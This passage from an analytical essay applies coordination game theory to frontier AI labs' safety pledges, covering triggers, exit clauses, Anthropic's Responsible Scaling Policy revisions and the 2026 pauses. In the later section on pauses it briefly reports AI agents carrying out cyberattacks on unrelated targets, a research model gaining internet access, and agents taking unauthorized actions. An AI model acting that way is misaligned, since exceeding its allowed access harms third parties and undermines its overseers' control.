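The case for coarse signals depends on the designer wanting the regime to survive. That aim is reasonable for a sound bank, but some safety pledges deserve to fail. If a pledge protects nobody and only makes its signatories look responsible, a grade that helps it survive does harm, and the public needs enough detail to recognize such a pledge. Frontier labs often judge their own compliance, so a bare "pass" from a lab would deserve little trust. Outside graders make mistakes too, and other experts need to see the tests and the reasoning to catch them.

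Safety researchers also need the detail. To prevent the next failure, they have to know what the AI system did, under what conditions, and which safeguards it got past. If faster safety research makes racing less attractive, as it does in several of the models above, then publishing technical findings also supports pledges, an effect that the models of disclosure leave out.

Taken to its conclusion, the purely strategic case for secrecy also supports misleading people, which is uncomfortable. In *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation* (2022), the policy that best protects a regime gives some people a signal matching its true strength and others a signal of slightly greater strength. Public signals always protect the regime less well. Such a scheme would probably not last long among six labs whose employees know one another and change jobs, and its discovery would discredit every later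 announcement by the same source.

Accurate public information may also be less dangerous than the equations imply. In an experiment by Heinemann and colleagues, students who were all shown the true payoff cooperated slightly more than those with private estimates. The experiment doesn't test how people respond to a noisy report, because the payoff they saw was exact. Still, it is better evidence about how people behave than the existence of a second equilibrium in theory.

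Coarse signals therefore seem justified only for a few kinds of information, mainly running estimates of how close a pledge is to collapse. A monthly index that put an accord's strength at 0.5 would not help anyone keep a promise, and it might give all the labs the same reason to doubt the accord at once. Evidence about danger, test methods and past conduct should be public by default. If details would expose a security weakness or help a rival catch up, an outside assessor can publish only the grade at first and release the rest on a date set before anyone knows the result.

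## Writing triggers and exit clauses

The wording of a pledge also shapes what labs expect of one another. A trigger is a stated condition that puts a duty into effect, such as a model reaching a capability level that requires stronger safeguards. An exit clause states a condition that frees a lab from its pledge, such as a rival releasing a model without comparable safeguards. Drafters have to choose how precise to make the trigger, whether the duty should depend on what rivals do, and when the pledge should take effect.

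| Choice | Firmer wording | More cautious wording |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty begins | At a test score or computing level that anyone can check | When the lab judges that a model has become dangerous |
| Whether it depends on rivals | The duty holds whatever they do | The duty lapses if rivals ignore it |
| When the pledge takes effect | On signature | Once enough labs have signed |

### Triggers that labs can't measure sharply

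A precise trigger makes breaches easier to spot. Knowing where the real danger begins can help more, because it can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student had ten chips worth 10 cents each and ten worth €1 each, plus a separate fund of €20. Each contributed chip paid every player in the group 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before choosing, players could announce how much they planned to contribute.

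If everyone gives 15 chips, the group just reaches the threshold of 150. A player who held back one €1 chip would save €1 and lose €15.05, so nobody wants to. If nobody else gives anything, one player's 20 chips can't reach the threshold, so everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, which makes this a coordination game.

In another version, players contributed knowing only that the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. Within that range, each additional chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. With the 5-cent return, a €1 chip brings its contributor 20 cents and the whole group €2. Everyone would be better off if all players contributed everything, but each player gains by holding back, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

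Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the loss, while cooperation collapsed in groups that didn't know it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. In *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the uncertain range and found that behaviour changed sharply at a dividing line. With the payoffs above, the line falls at a range a little under 16 chips wide, where one more €1 chip just pays for itself. Players can sustain cooperation if they know that the threshold is between 143 and 157, but not if they know only that it is between 135 and 165.

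AI labs are probably on the wrong side of such a line. If models become uncontrollable somewhere within a wide range of capability, each step forward earns a lab private profits and adds a small risk that all labs share. Drafters can place a sharp trigger inside that range, but a lab that goes slightly past it still adds only a small risk. The trigger therefore needs its own consequence, such as a penalty, to motivate labs as the €15 loss at exactly 150 chips motivated the students. The analogy is imperfect because the students' chips added up, whereas one lab could cross a dangerous level alone.

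In a February 2026 post about version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) described running into this measurement problem, reporting that preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk of them helping someone make weapons was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

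Anthropic also had trouble defining its threshold for AI that automates AI research. In February 2026 the threshold was a model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that "progress" could mean either total progress or researchers' productivity. In April the company specified total progress, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly accelerated research while other factors slowed it by as much. Each revision is reasonable, but a rival that read all three versions would still struggle to predict when Anthropic's duties begin.

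One way drafters have tried to get around this is to set the trigger early. In 2023 Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) and to leave a sixfold margin before the real danger level. A year later it dropped the sixfold figure because its techniques couldn't support confident predictions about the margin.

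Another option is to put the burden of proof on the lab. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if the company couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards under this rule without being sure that its models needed them. But it found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for asking other labs and governments to do the same.

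A lab can also use a measurable stand-in for danger. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds that labs could cross only after showing their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Labs could compare perplexity more easily than danger, but later training can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity. A lab's models could therefore become much more dangerous without reaching the trigger. OpenAI also proposes other tests and has not yet said where the thresholds should be.

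### How one departure can empty a pledge

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined a crowd in which each person joins a riot once a certain number of others have joined. The same model applies to labs leaving a pledge. In the next table, each lab leaves once a given number of others have left, and the two groups differ only in how many exits lab B waits for.

| Lab | Exits it waits for, group 1 | Exits it waits for, group 2 |
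|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 4 |
| **Labs that leave** | **All five** | **Only A** |

In group 1, A's exit prompts B's, the two together prompt C's, and so on until nobody is left. In group 2, A leaves and nobody follows, because B and C are both waiting for a second exit. The average number of exits that a lab waits for is 2 in group 1 and 2.2 in group 2, so an observer who knew only the averages would expect similar results. Group 2 can still unravel if D then leaves for reasons of its own, because B and C would follow, and then E.

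An exit clause in a pledge sets how many labs must leave before the rest may. If every lab may leave as soon as one rival does, a single departure releases them all. Suppose each of five labs has a 5 per cent chance per year of leaving for its own reasons, independently of the others. At least one will leave in 23 per cent of years, but two or more will leave in only about 2 per cent. Requiring two exits instead of one makes the release of the remaining labs about ten times less likely.

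The number of exits that should release a lab depends on how many partners it needs for the pledge to be worth keeping. In the earlier example of a pledge among five labs, keeping the pledge was worth 3 to a lab if one rival had left, nothing if two had, and −4 if three had. A clause that released labs after one exit would free them from a pledge that still benefited them. If the clause required four exits, labs would still be bound after three, when keeping the pledge already harmed them.

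Exit clauses make a pledge safer to join, because a lab that finds itself alone can stop. In that example, capping the lone keeper's loss was enough to save the pledge. Exit clauses also make leaving less damaging to a lab's reputation, because a lab that would otherwise have broken its word can say it used a clause everyone had agreed to. In the formula θ\* = 1 − *c*/*b*, the clause reduces both *b*, what a lab loses by being caught in a collapse, and *c*, what it loses by abandoning the pledge.

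| | *c* | *b* | Tipping point (θ\*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit clause | 4 | 10 | 0.6 |
| A clause that only limits the loss | 4 | 5 | 0.2 |
| A clause that also excuses leaving early | 1 | 5 | 0.8 |

The clause lowers the tipping point only if it reduces *b* by a larger proportion than *c*. Drafters should therefore make it hard to use the clause as an excuse. If the clause requires an outside body to confirm that rivals have dropped their safeguards, a lab that leaves earlier on a rumour still faces the full consequences of breaking its word. The confirmation must come quickly, though, or the labs that wait for it will suffer most of the loss that the clause was meant to prevent.

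### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

A pledge can also protect its first signatories by not binding them until others have joined. Economists call this an assurance contract. Crowdfunding sites use one when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target. *Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) models groups that raise money for a shared project and refund everyone if the total falls short. If members know how much each of them values the project, the group funds it whenever it is worth the cost, at least in the equilibria that survive small mistakes by members.

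In the earlier stag hunt, a lab that kept the pledge alone got 0. If the pledge takes effect only when both labs sign, a lab that signs gets 4 if its rival also signs and 3 if it doesn't, so signing can't leave it worse off. But a lab that expects its rival to refuse sees no gain in signing, so two pessimistic labs might both stay out.

Tabarrok (1998) proposed a remedy in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts*. The organiser promises a bonus to anyone who signs if too few others do. With a bonus of 0.5, a lab that signs gets 4 if the pledge takes effect and 3.5 if it fails, so signing is better whatever its rival does. If both labs sign for this reason, the pledge takes effect and the organiser pays no bonus.

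With more than two labs, the organiser has to choose how many signatures to require. In the five-lab example, keeping the pledge was worth −1 on average under the equal-likelihood belief. If the pledge takes effect only when at least three labs have signed, signing is worth 1.8 on average, assuming a lab outside the pledge earns the same whatever the others do. Requiring all five signatures lowers this to 1.2, because the pledge takes effect less often.

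A lab outside a pledge may well profit from its rivals' restraint. If a pledge among five labs takes effect with four signatures, each lab would like to be the one that doesn't sign. Requiring all five signatures removes this temptation, because no lab can stay out while the others are bound, but it gives every lab a veto. Treaties often compromise by requiring a minimum number of members that together meet some measure of size. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances needed ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption.

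A minimum-participation clause does more to get labs to join a pledge than to make them keep it. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, two labs would sign a pledge that takes effect only if both sign, because each prefers the payoff when both show restraint (4) to the payoff when neither does (3). But once the pledge was in effect, either lab could get 5 by abandoning it while the other kept it. Fundraisers avoid this problem by collecting contributions early and holding them until the deadline, but a lab has no way to hand over its future restraint.

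Drafters should require more signatories to start a pledge than to keep it in force. Suppose a pledge open to five labs takes effect with four signatures and lapses when fewer than four signatories remain. If only four labs sign, the first departure ends it. Requiring four to start and three to continue would let the pledge survive one departure.

Anthropic has argued for something close to a minimum-participation clause for slowing down. Quartz (2026) reported in June that the company wanted several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and wanted each to be able to verify that the others had stopped. One reason it gave was that verification is difficult, since "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". No such agreement exists, so a lab taking this approach has no duty to stop until one does.

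### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's original promise didn't depend on what anyone else did. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), assigned models to AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs, and required stricter security and testing for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models outgrew its safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

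Anthropic's 2023 policy left the company little room to cite rivals as a reason for loosening its rules. Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous language models would not make its own acceptable, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom." It could imagine loosening its rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments first and explain itself publicly as far as possible. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government, called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

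The next versions kept the central promise but changed the terms around it. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced fixed tests with a more general requirement to show that a model was far enough below the danger thresholds. It also doubled the maximum time between full assessments to six months. Anthropic admitted small breaches of the first version as well. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In March 2025, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

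By May 2025 the policy also contained an exit clause. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, an argument it had rejected in 2023. It promised that if it lowered its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

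Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the unconditional promise. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from the safeguards it thinks the whole industry needs, and wrote of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also began publishing safety goals that it grades itself against and regular reports on its models' risks. The remaining duties to delay are in an appendix on competitors and apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

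| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed its rivals' safety, delaying if necessary |
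| It has strong evidence that a rival uses a much better safeguard that it could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first promise resembles Fudenberg and Koh's pacing pattern, in which a leader waits for its rival or for safety research to catch up. But the appendix gives Anthropic no duty to delay in the situation that worries most people, a close race in which at least one lab is careless. Anthropic also has no such duty when it can't tell what its rivals are doing, because both of the duties to delay require clear or strong evidence about them. By contrast, the 2025 rules required the company to be careful when it was unsure about its own model.

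In its February post, Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change: the danger thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no single company could meet the strictest requirements. To illustrate the third, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". In the policy, Anthropic added that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their influence. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

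The company has revised the policy four more times. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause even when the appendix doesn't require it. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults on policy changes, the power to request external reviews of its risk reports. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, keeps the appendix's three promises. When a major reason for going ahead is that Anthropic would add little to the risk its rivals already pose, the policy also requires both the board and the trust to approve the risk report, and the company to explain how it compares with its competitors.

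### Was it a broken promise?

Critics who accuse Anthropic of breaking its promise can rely mostly on the company's own words. Anthropic described the pause commitment as unilateral, presented it as the policy's most notable feature and said the company would plan its finances around it. Then, as models approached the higher levels, it decided to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". A commitment to pause at a threshold gives rivals little assurance if the lab can change the threshold as it approaches.

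In a personal post defending the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". He is right that the policy could be revised, since the 2023 version set out a procedure for updates. But the warning he describes fits the 2025 footnote much better than the 2023 policy, whose emergency clause concerned a rogue state on the verge of causing a catastrophe.

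Whether Anthropic broke its word therefore depends on whether it promised to pause unconditionally or to pause unless it changed its mind. It followed its own procedure for changing the policy, so it didn't breach the text as a lab would by secretly training a forbidden model. But under the definition used here, a lab abandons a pledge if it openly drops or weakens it, as Anthropic did with the unconditional duty to pause.

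*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, takes a middle position. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. It values the new reports, though they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In such a cascade, a departure by the most cautious lab has more influence than most.

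The model of expectations partly explains why Anthropic changed its policy. Anthropic acted because it expected rivals to go ahead without strong safeguards, not because one already had, much as depositors withdraw their money from a bank that is still paying. But better assurances from rivals would not have made the thresholds easier to measure, and even several cooperating labs might have needed government help to protect their models from the most capable states.

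Anthropic has continued to hold back models since the change. In September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks after incidents involving its agents. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, which the company may extend in January. Reports differ on what the company delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the model's public release and limits on employees' use of it, whereas *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) says the company pushed back training.

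According to Nolan, Amodei described the November decision to delay as proactive, not a response to an incident. The decision suggests that a lab can drop a duty to pause and still pause. But discretionary delays are less useful to rivals than a trigger, because rivals can't predict when the next delay will come or how long it will last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) argues that a lab's example still influences others, because job candidates favour careful companies and competitors then copy those companies' practices. If he is right, a lab benefits from holding back first, but this probably works better for cheap safeguards than for long pauses.

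### What the companies' clauses allow

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have clauses about rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

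OpenAI may soon replace that wording. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework that contains it. On 1 September, OpenAI was still using the framework to classify its new model Astra, according to its *Path to Astra*. At the end of September, it was still working on rules for the safety arguments it wants to require before training continues.

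Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is less specific. The company presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which would protect society only if all relevant developers provided similar protection. It says its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. It does not specify how many rivals would have to go without such measures, how strong the evidence of that must be, or what minimum safeguards it would keep regardless.

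These clauses leave the three companies exposed to the same event. If a fourth developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements, Google DeepMind may decide that too few others are taking part, and Anthropic no longer has strong evidence that all its rivals are careful. The Granovetter example assumes that labs wait for different numbers of exits, but here each of the three would be free to relax after that one release, without waiting for another to leave.

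OpenAI's condition about overall risk offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose the fourth developer's release creates a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and each of four other labs would add 2 percentage points by relaxing its safeguards. Each lab can truthfully call its own addition small, but together they would add 8 points. The condition that a lab stay more protective than its rival is also weak if the rival is the most careless developer, whereas a fixed minimum would apply however careless that developer was.

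A pledge among five labs could combine these lessons. If only one lab dropped a safeguard, the others would still have to keep theirs. If an outside body with enough access to the labs, perhaps through embedded evaluators, found that two had dropped it, the others could reduce theirs to a minimum stated in advance. The original duty would return after 90 days unless the outside body confirmed its finding again. Each lab would then know before signing how much it could lose by staying in the pledge and how far its rivals could weaken their safeguards.

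## Accounting for large labs, the order of moves and outsiders

The tipping-point calculations so far assume that all labs are equal and choose at the same time, and they leave out developers who never sign a commitment.

### One large player

During the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Malaysian prime minister Mahathir Mohamad blamed the financier George Soros for attacks on the region's currencies. Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004), in *Does One Soros Make a Difference?*, tested the idea by adding one large trader to the standard model of a currency attack. The large trader controls a share λ of the money available for selling the currency, and many small traders control the rest. Anyone who sells gains if the currency's peg breaks and loses if it holds.

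Without the large trader, the tipping point is 1 − *c*/*b*. If *c*/*b* is 0.4, pegs with a strength below 0.6 fall. If one trader has 30 per cent of the money and knows much more about the peg than anyone else, it sells whenever its own sales would complete a successful attack, and the small traders know this. A small trader at the margin therefore expects the share of money sold to lie anywhere from 0.3 to 1, with every value equally likely, instead of anywhere from 0 to 1. With λ as the large trader's share of the money, the tipping point rises to 1 − (1 − λ)*c*/*b*, which is 0.72 here. The large trader adds its own sales to the attack and also makes the small traders more willing to sell.

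The effect can disappear if the large trader knows much less than the small ones, who then can't predict what it will do. In this example, the tipping point stays at 0.6 when a badly informed trader has up to 40 per cent of the money.

This trader corresponds to a large lab that would profit from a safety pledge's collapse. But many large labs would prefer the pledge to hold, as long as others keep it too. Corsetti and colleagues mention such a case only in their conclusion, saying that a large investor with assets in the threatened currency would make attacks less likely. Their formulas apply to this case if keeping the pledge is substituted for selling the currency. A small lab then expects the share of departures to lie between 0 and 0.7, and the tipping point falls to (1 − λ)(1 − *c*/*b*), or 0.42.

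| Tipping point with λ = 0.3 and *c*/*b* = 0.4 | Large lab gains from a collapse | Large lab gains if the pledge holds |
|---|---|---|
| No large lab | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| All choose at once; large lab knows much less | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| All choose at once; large lab knows much more | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Large lab visibly goes first; knows much less | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Large lab visibly goes first; knows much more | 1 | 0 |

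When a large lab visibly moves first, the others no longer have to guess what it will do, so its move matters even if the lab is badly informed. If the lab moves first and is much better informed than the others, they ignore their own evidence and copy it. Every pledge that could either hold or fail then does whichever the large lab wants. The lab's size doesn't affect the outcome in this case, because it influences the others only through what its choice reveals.

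These results hold in the limit of very small errors, and the evidence from real crises is mixed. Corsetti and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund study that found hedge funds moved later than most other investors in 1997. A later international study group thought large traders might have mattered but couldn't agree on whether they had been pivotal. Before relying on a pledge's biggest signatory, an organiser should still find out whether that signatory would gain or lose if the pledge collapsed.

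### Whose incentives to change first

In *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, Sákovics and Steiner (2012) consider an organiser who can afford to reward only some players for cooperating. Suppose a pledge works only if two labs both keep it, and each lab gives up 3 by keeping it. If the pledge works, lab A gains 4 and lab B gains 10, before subtracting the 3. A will then keep the pledge only if it is at least 75 per cent sure that B will, and B only if it is at least 30 per cent sure that A will. Under risk dominance, both labs keep it only if these two figures add up to no more than 100 per cent, and here they add up to 105.

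The organiser can close the gap by paying A 0.2, which lowers A's required confidence to 70 per cent, or by paying B 0.5, which lowers B's to 25 per cent. Paying A is cheaper, even though A cares less about the pledge. B has so much to gain that it will follow once A looks more likely to stay.

With many labs, the tipping point is 1 minus the average of *c*/*b*, weighted by each lab's importance to the pledge. Paying a lab 1 for keeping the pledge lowers the tipping point by the lab's weight divided by its *b*. In this invented example, the tipping point starts at 0.71.

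| Lab | Weight | *c* | *b* | Tipping point after a payment of 1 to this lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 4 | 10 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 5 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | 0.66 |

Lab B is the best target for support because it matters a great deal to the pledge but would lose relatively little if the pledge collapsed. Lab A matters just as much, but it is more sensitive to what the other labs do, so supporting B also secures A's participation. Shopping malls give department stores large rent discounts for the same reason. The stores bring in customers for the smaller shops but depend little on those shops.

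Sákovics and Steiner show that starting with the labs closest to keeping the pledge anyway can waste money, because how much a lab needs before it will cooperate doesn't determine how much its cooperation influences the others. They also find that better-informed players deserve no priority. This seems to contradict the previous model, but all their players are individually small, so nobody watches any one of them for clues. With only a few labs, an organiser should probably start from Sákovics and Steiner's ranking and give extra weight to any lab that the others watch closely.

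The ranking may also depend on when labs can act. In *Who matters in dynamic coordination problems?*, however, Guimaraes and Jardanovski find that the best subsidy simply compensates each player for its effect on the others, regardless of how often each player gets to reconsider.

### When a first move brings others along

Suppose lab A moves first in the earlier stag hunt and lab B sees its choice. If A keeps the pledge, B does best to keep it too. A can foresee this, so it keeps the pledge, and the equilibrium in which both labs abandon it disappears. In the prisoner's dilemma or the game of chicken, B would do better to abandon the pledge if A kept it, so A would only give B a lead by keeping it.

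A may not know which of these games B is playing. If A goes first, it gains 1 if B follows and loses 3 if B doesn't, so it again needs to be more than 75 per cent sure that B will follow. If A can instead run a short trial and stop after a few weeks with a loss of only 0.25, it needs to be just more than 20 per cent sure.

Short trials are also less convincing. In the currency model, the large trader goes first because it wants others to follow, and the small traders wait because they lose nothing by waiting. The large trader also loses nothing by moving early, and nobody can take back a sale. A lab that pauses first, however, loses time to its rivals and can restart whenever it likes.

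Rivals may also doubt the leader's motives. After Anthropic and OpenAI called for limits on 30 November, InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese news article, collected online comments accusing the two labs of trying to hold back their competitors. But suspicion doesn't necessarily cancel a leader's influence. *Influential Opinion Leaders* (Steiner and Stewart, 2012) models followers who watch the early choices of experts with interests of their own. In the model, the outcome still leans towards the experts' interests, even though the followers know about the bias and allow for it.

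Being ahead gives a lab more influence over its rivals, but it also pushes the whole field forward. Amodei acknowledges this tension but maintains that Anthropic's record supports its strategy of leading by example. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race as well as to adopt better practices, and that those practices are still far from adequate. The disagreement matters for first moves because a lab can set an example of restraint without being ahead.

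### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in the second half of 2026. On 18 August, according to Axios, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, now known as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described a second, broader pause. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now runs frontier training without live internet access.

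Both pauses look like internal caution. OpenAI had found a problem in its own systems, and it resumed work without waiting for rivals to act. At the time of the first pause, Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back but that the labs had no formal agreement to slow down.

There is no clear public sign that any rival slowed down because OpenAI did. Anthropic suspended some training around that time, but this followed incidents involving its own agents. Google DeepMind seems to have sped up. 凤凰网's *AI巨头同日表态* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says Google DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, attributed faster Gemini releases partly to AI's growing role in AI research. That explanation doesn't involve OpenAI's pauses, so it doesn't show that Google was exploiting them.

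Even if another lab had slowed at the same time, it would be hard to tell why. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives the Hugging Face incident as one of two reasons for slowing down, and urges every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. A lab that followed this advice would be reacting to evidence of danger, and might have slowed even if OpenAI had never paused.

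Anthropic's moves in the autumn were more clearly meant to set an example. In September it promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the promise (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November had two purposes. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei also presented Anthropic's steps as a demonstration of the rules he wanted Congress to pass. Two news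 reports conflicted over what the company had delayed, and both were partly right. The measures listed in Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, also include a halt to general releases of new frontier models until Anthropic improves its filters against misuse.

| Step | Length | Main reason given | Rivals' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops some reinforcement learning (August) | Two weeks | Possible misalignment | None visible |
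| OpenAI stops training and testing its top models (September) | 11 days | A model had gained internet access | None visible |
| Anthropic promises access for embedded evaluators (September) | Continuing | To let outsiders check its conduct | OpenAI promised the same |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (November) | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment | OpenAI proposed capability limits but no waiting period |

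The only step that a rival quickly promised to copy was the one that caused the least delay. A handful of cases can't prove much, but we would expect this if labs face a coordination game over giving evaluators access and something closer to a prisoner's dilemma over speed.

Even Anthropic's delay may have been only a small sacrifice. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues during the delay, though he thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. Investors didn't seem alarmed either. Anthropic's newly listed shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh. A first move that sacrifices little is easier for a cautious rival to copy, but it does less to convince a sceptical one.

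Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on more capable ones. Lifland thinks that if the company kept this up as AI took over AI research, it would matter more than the pretraining delay and would push back the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. A rival could copy the rule and later lengthen the waiting period, so the rule matters more to it than the number of days.

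A lab that wants rivals to match a pause should tell them in advance what would extend it. For example, it could promise to pause for six weeks, and then for another six if two named rivals do the same. The rivals would know that their own restraint would lengthen the lab's pause, and the lab would know after six weeks whether to end it.

### Developers who have signed nothing

A developer outside a pledge affects it much as the large, well-informed lab that gains from a collapse does. If everyone knows that an outsider with a weight of 0.3 won't hold back, members start from 0.3 when they estimate the total share of developers racing. With *c*/*b* at 0.4, the tipping point again rises from 0.6 to 0.72. A pledge with a strength of 0.3 or less fails even if every member keeps it.

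An outsider's weight depends on whether it can reach the frontier. Microsoft and Amazon aren't among the six signatories of the September accord, but Siegler reports that both companies' chief executives have said they are comfortable with others leading at the frontier. As long as the executives mean it, the signatories can largely ignore both companies. If a pause let such a company catch up, its weight would grow during the pause.

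Chinese developers are the outsiders that worry American labs most. Amodei argued in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slow by more, he wrote, Chinese projects "will pull ahead, creating significant national security risk" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

### How long a lead can last

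Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead when it slows down, and the rival closes the gap by *r* months for every month the slowdown lasts. The slowdown can last *L*/*r* months before the rival catches up. If the rival works at the leader's old speed, *r* is 1 when the leader pauses completely and 0.5 when the leader works at half speed.

| Lead | Full pause (*r* = 1) | Half speed (*r* = 0.5) | Three-quarter speed (*r* = 0.25) |
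|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Gentler slowdowns last longer but don't gain more time overall. A developer with a six-month lead can work at half speed for a year before its rival catches up. It makes six months' progress in that year, so it reaches later capabilities six months later than it otherwise would. A full pause of six months causes the same delay. The total delay equals the lead as long as the rival keeps to the leader's old speed.

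A leader can slow down for longer if its rival slows too. If chip controls cut the rival to three quarters of the leader's old speed, a leader working at half speed loses only a quarter of a month of its lead each month. A six-month lead then lasts 24 months and gains 12 months of delay. A rival that advances partly by copying the leader will also slow down, because it will have less to copy.

Parekh reports that Amodei estimates American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China and rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. In September, Amodei wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if it gave "even an extra year or two". By his estimate, the lead alone would provide six to twelve months. To gain more time, the United States would have to slow China down or persuade it to slow down voluntarily.

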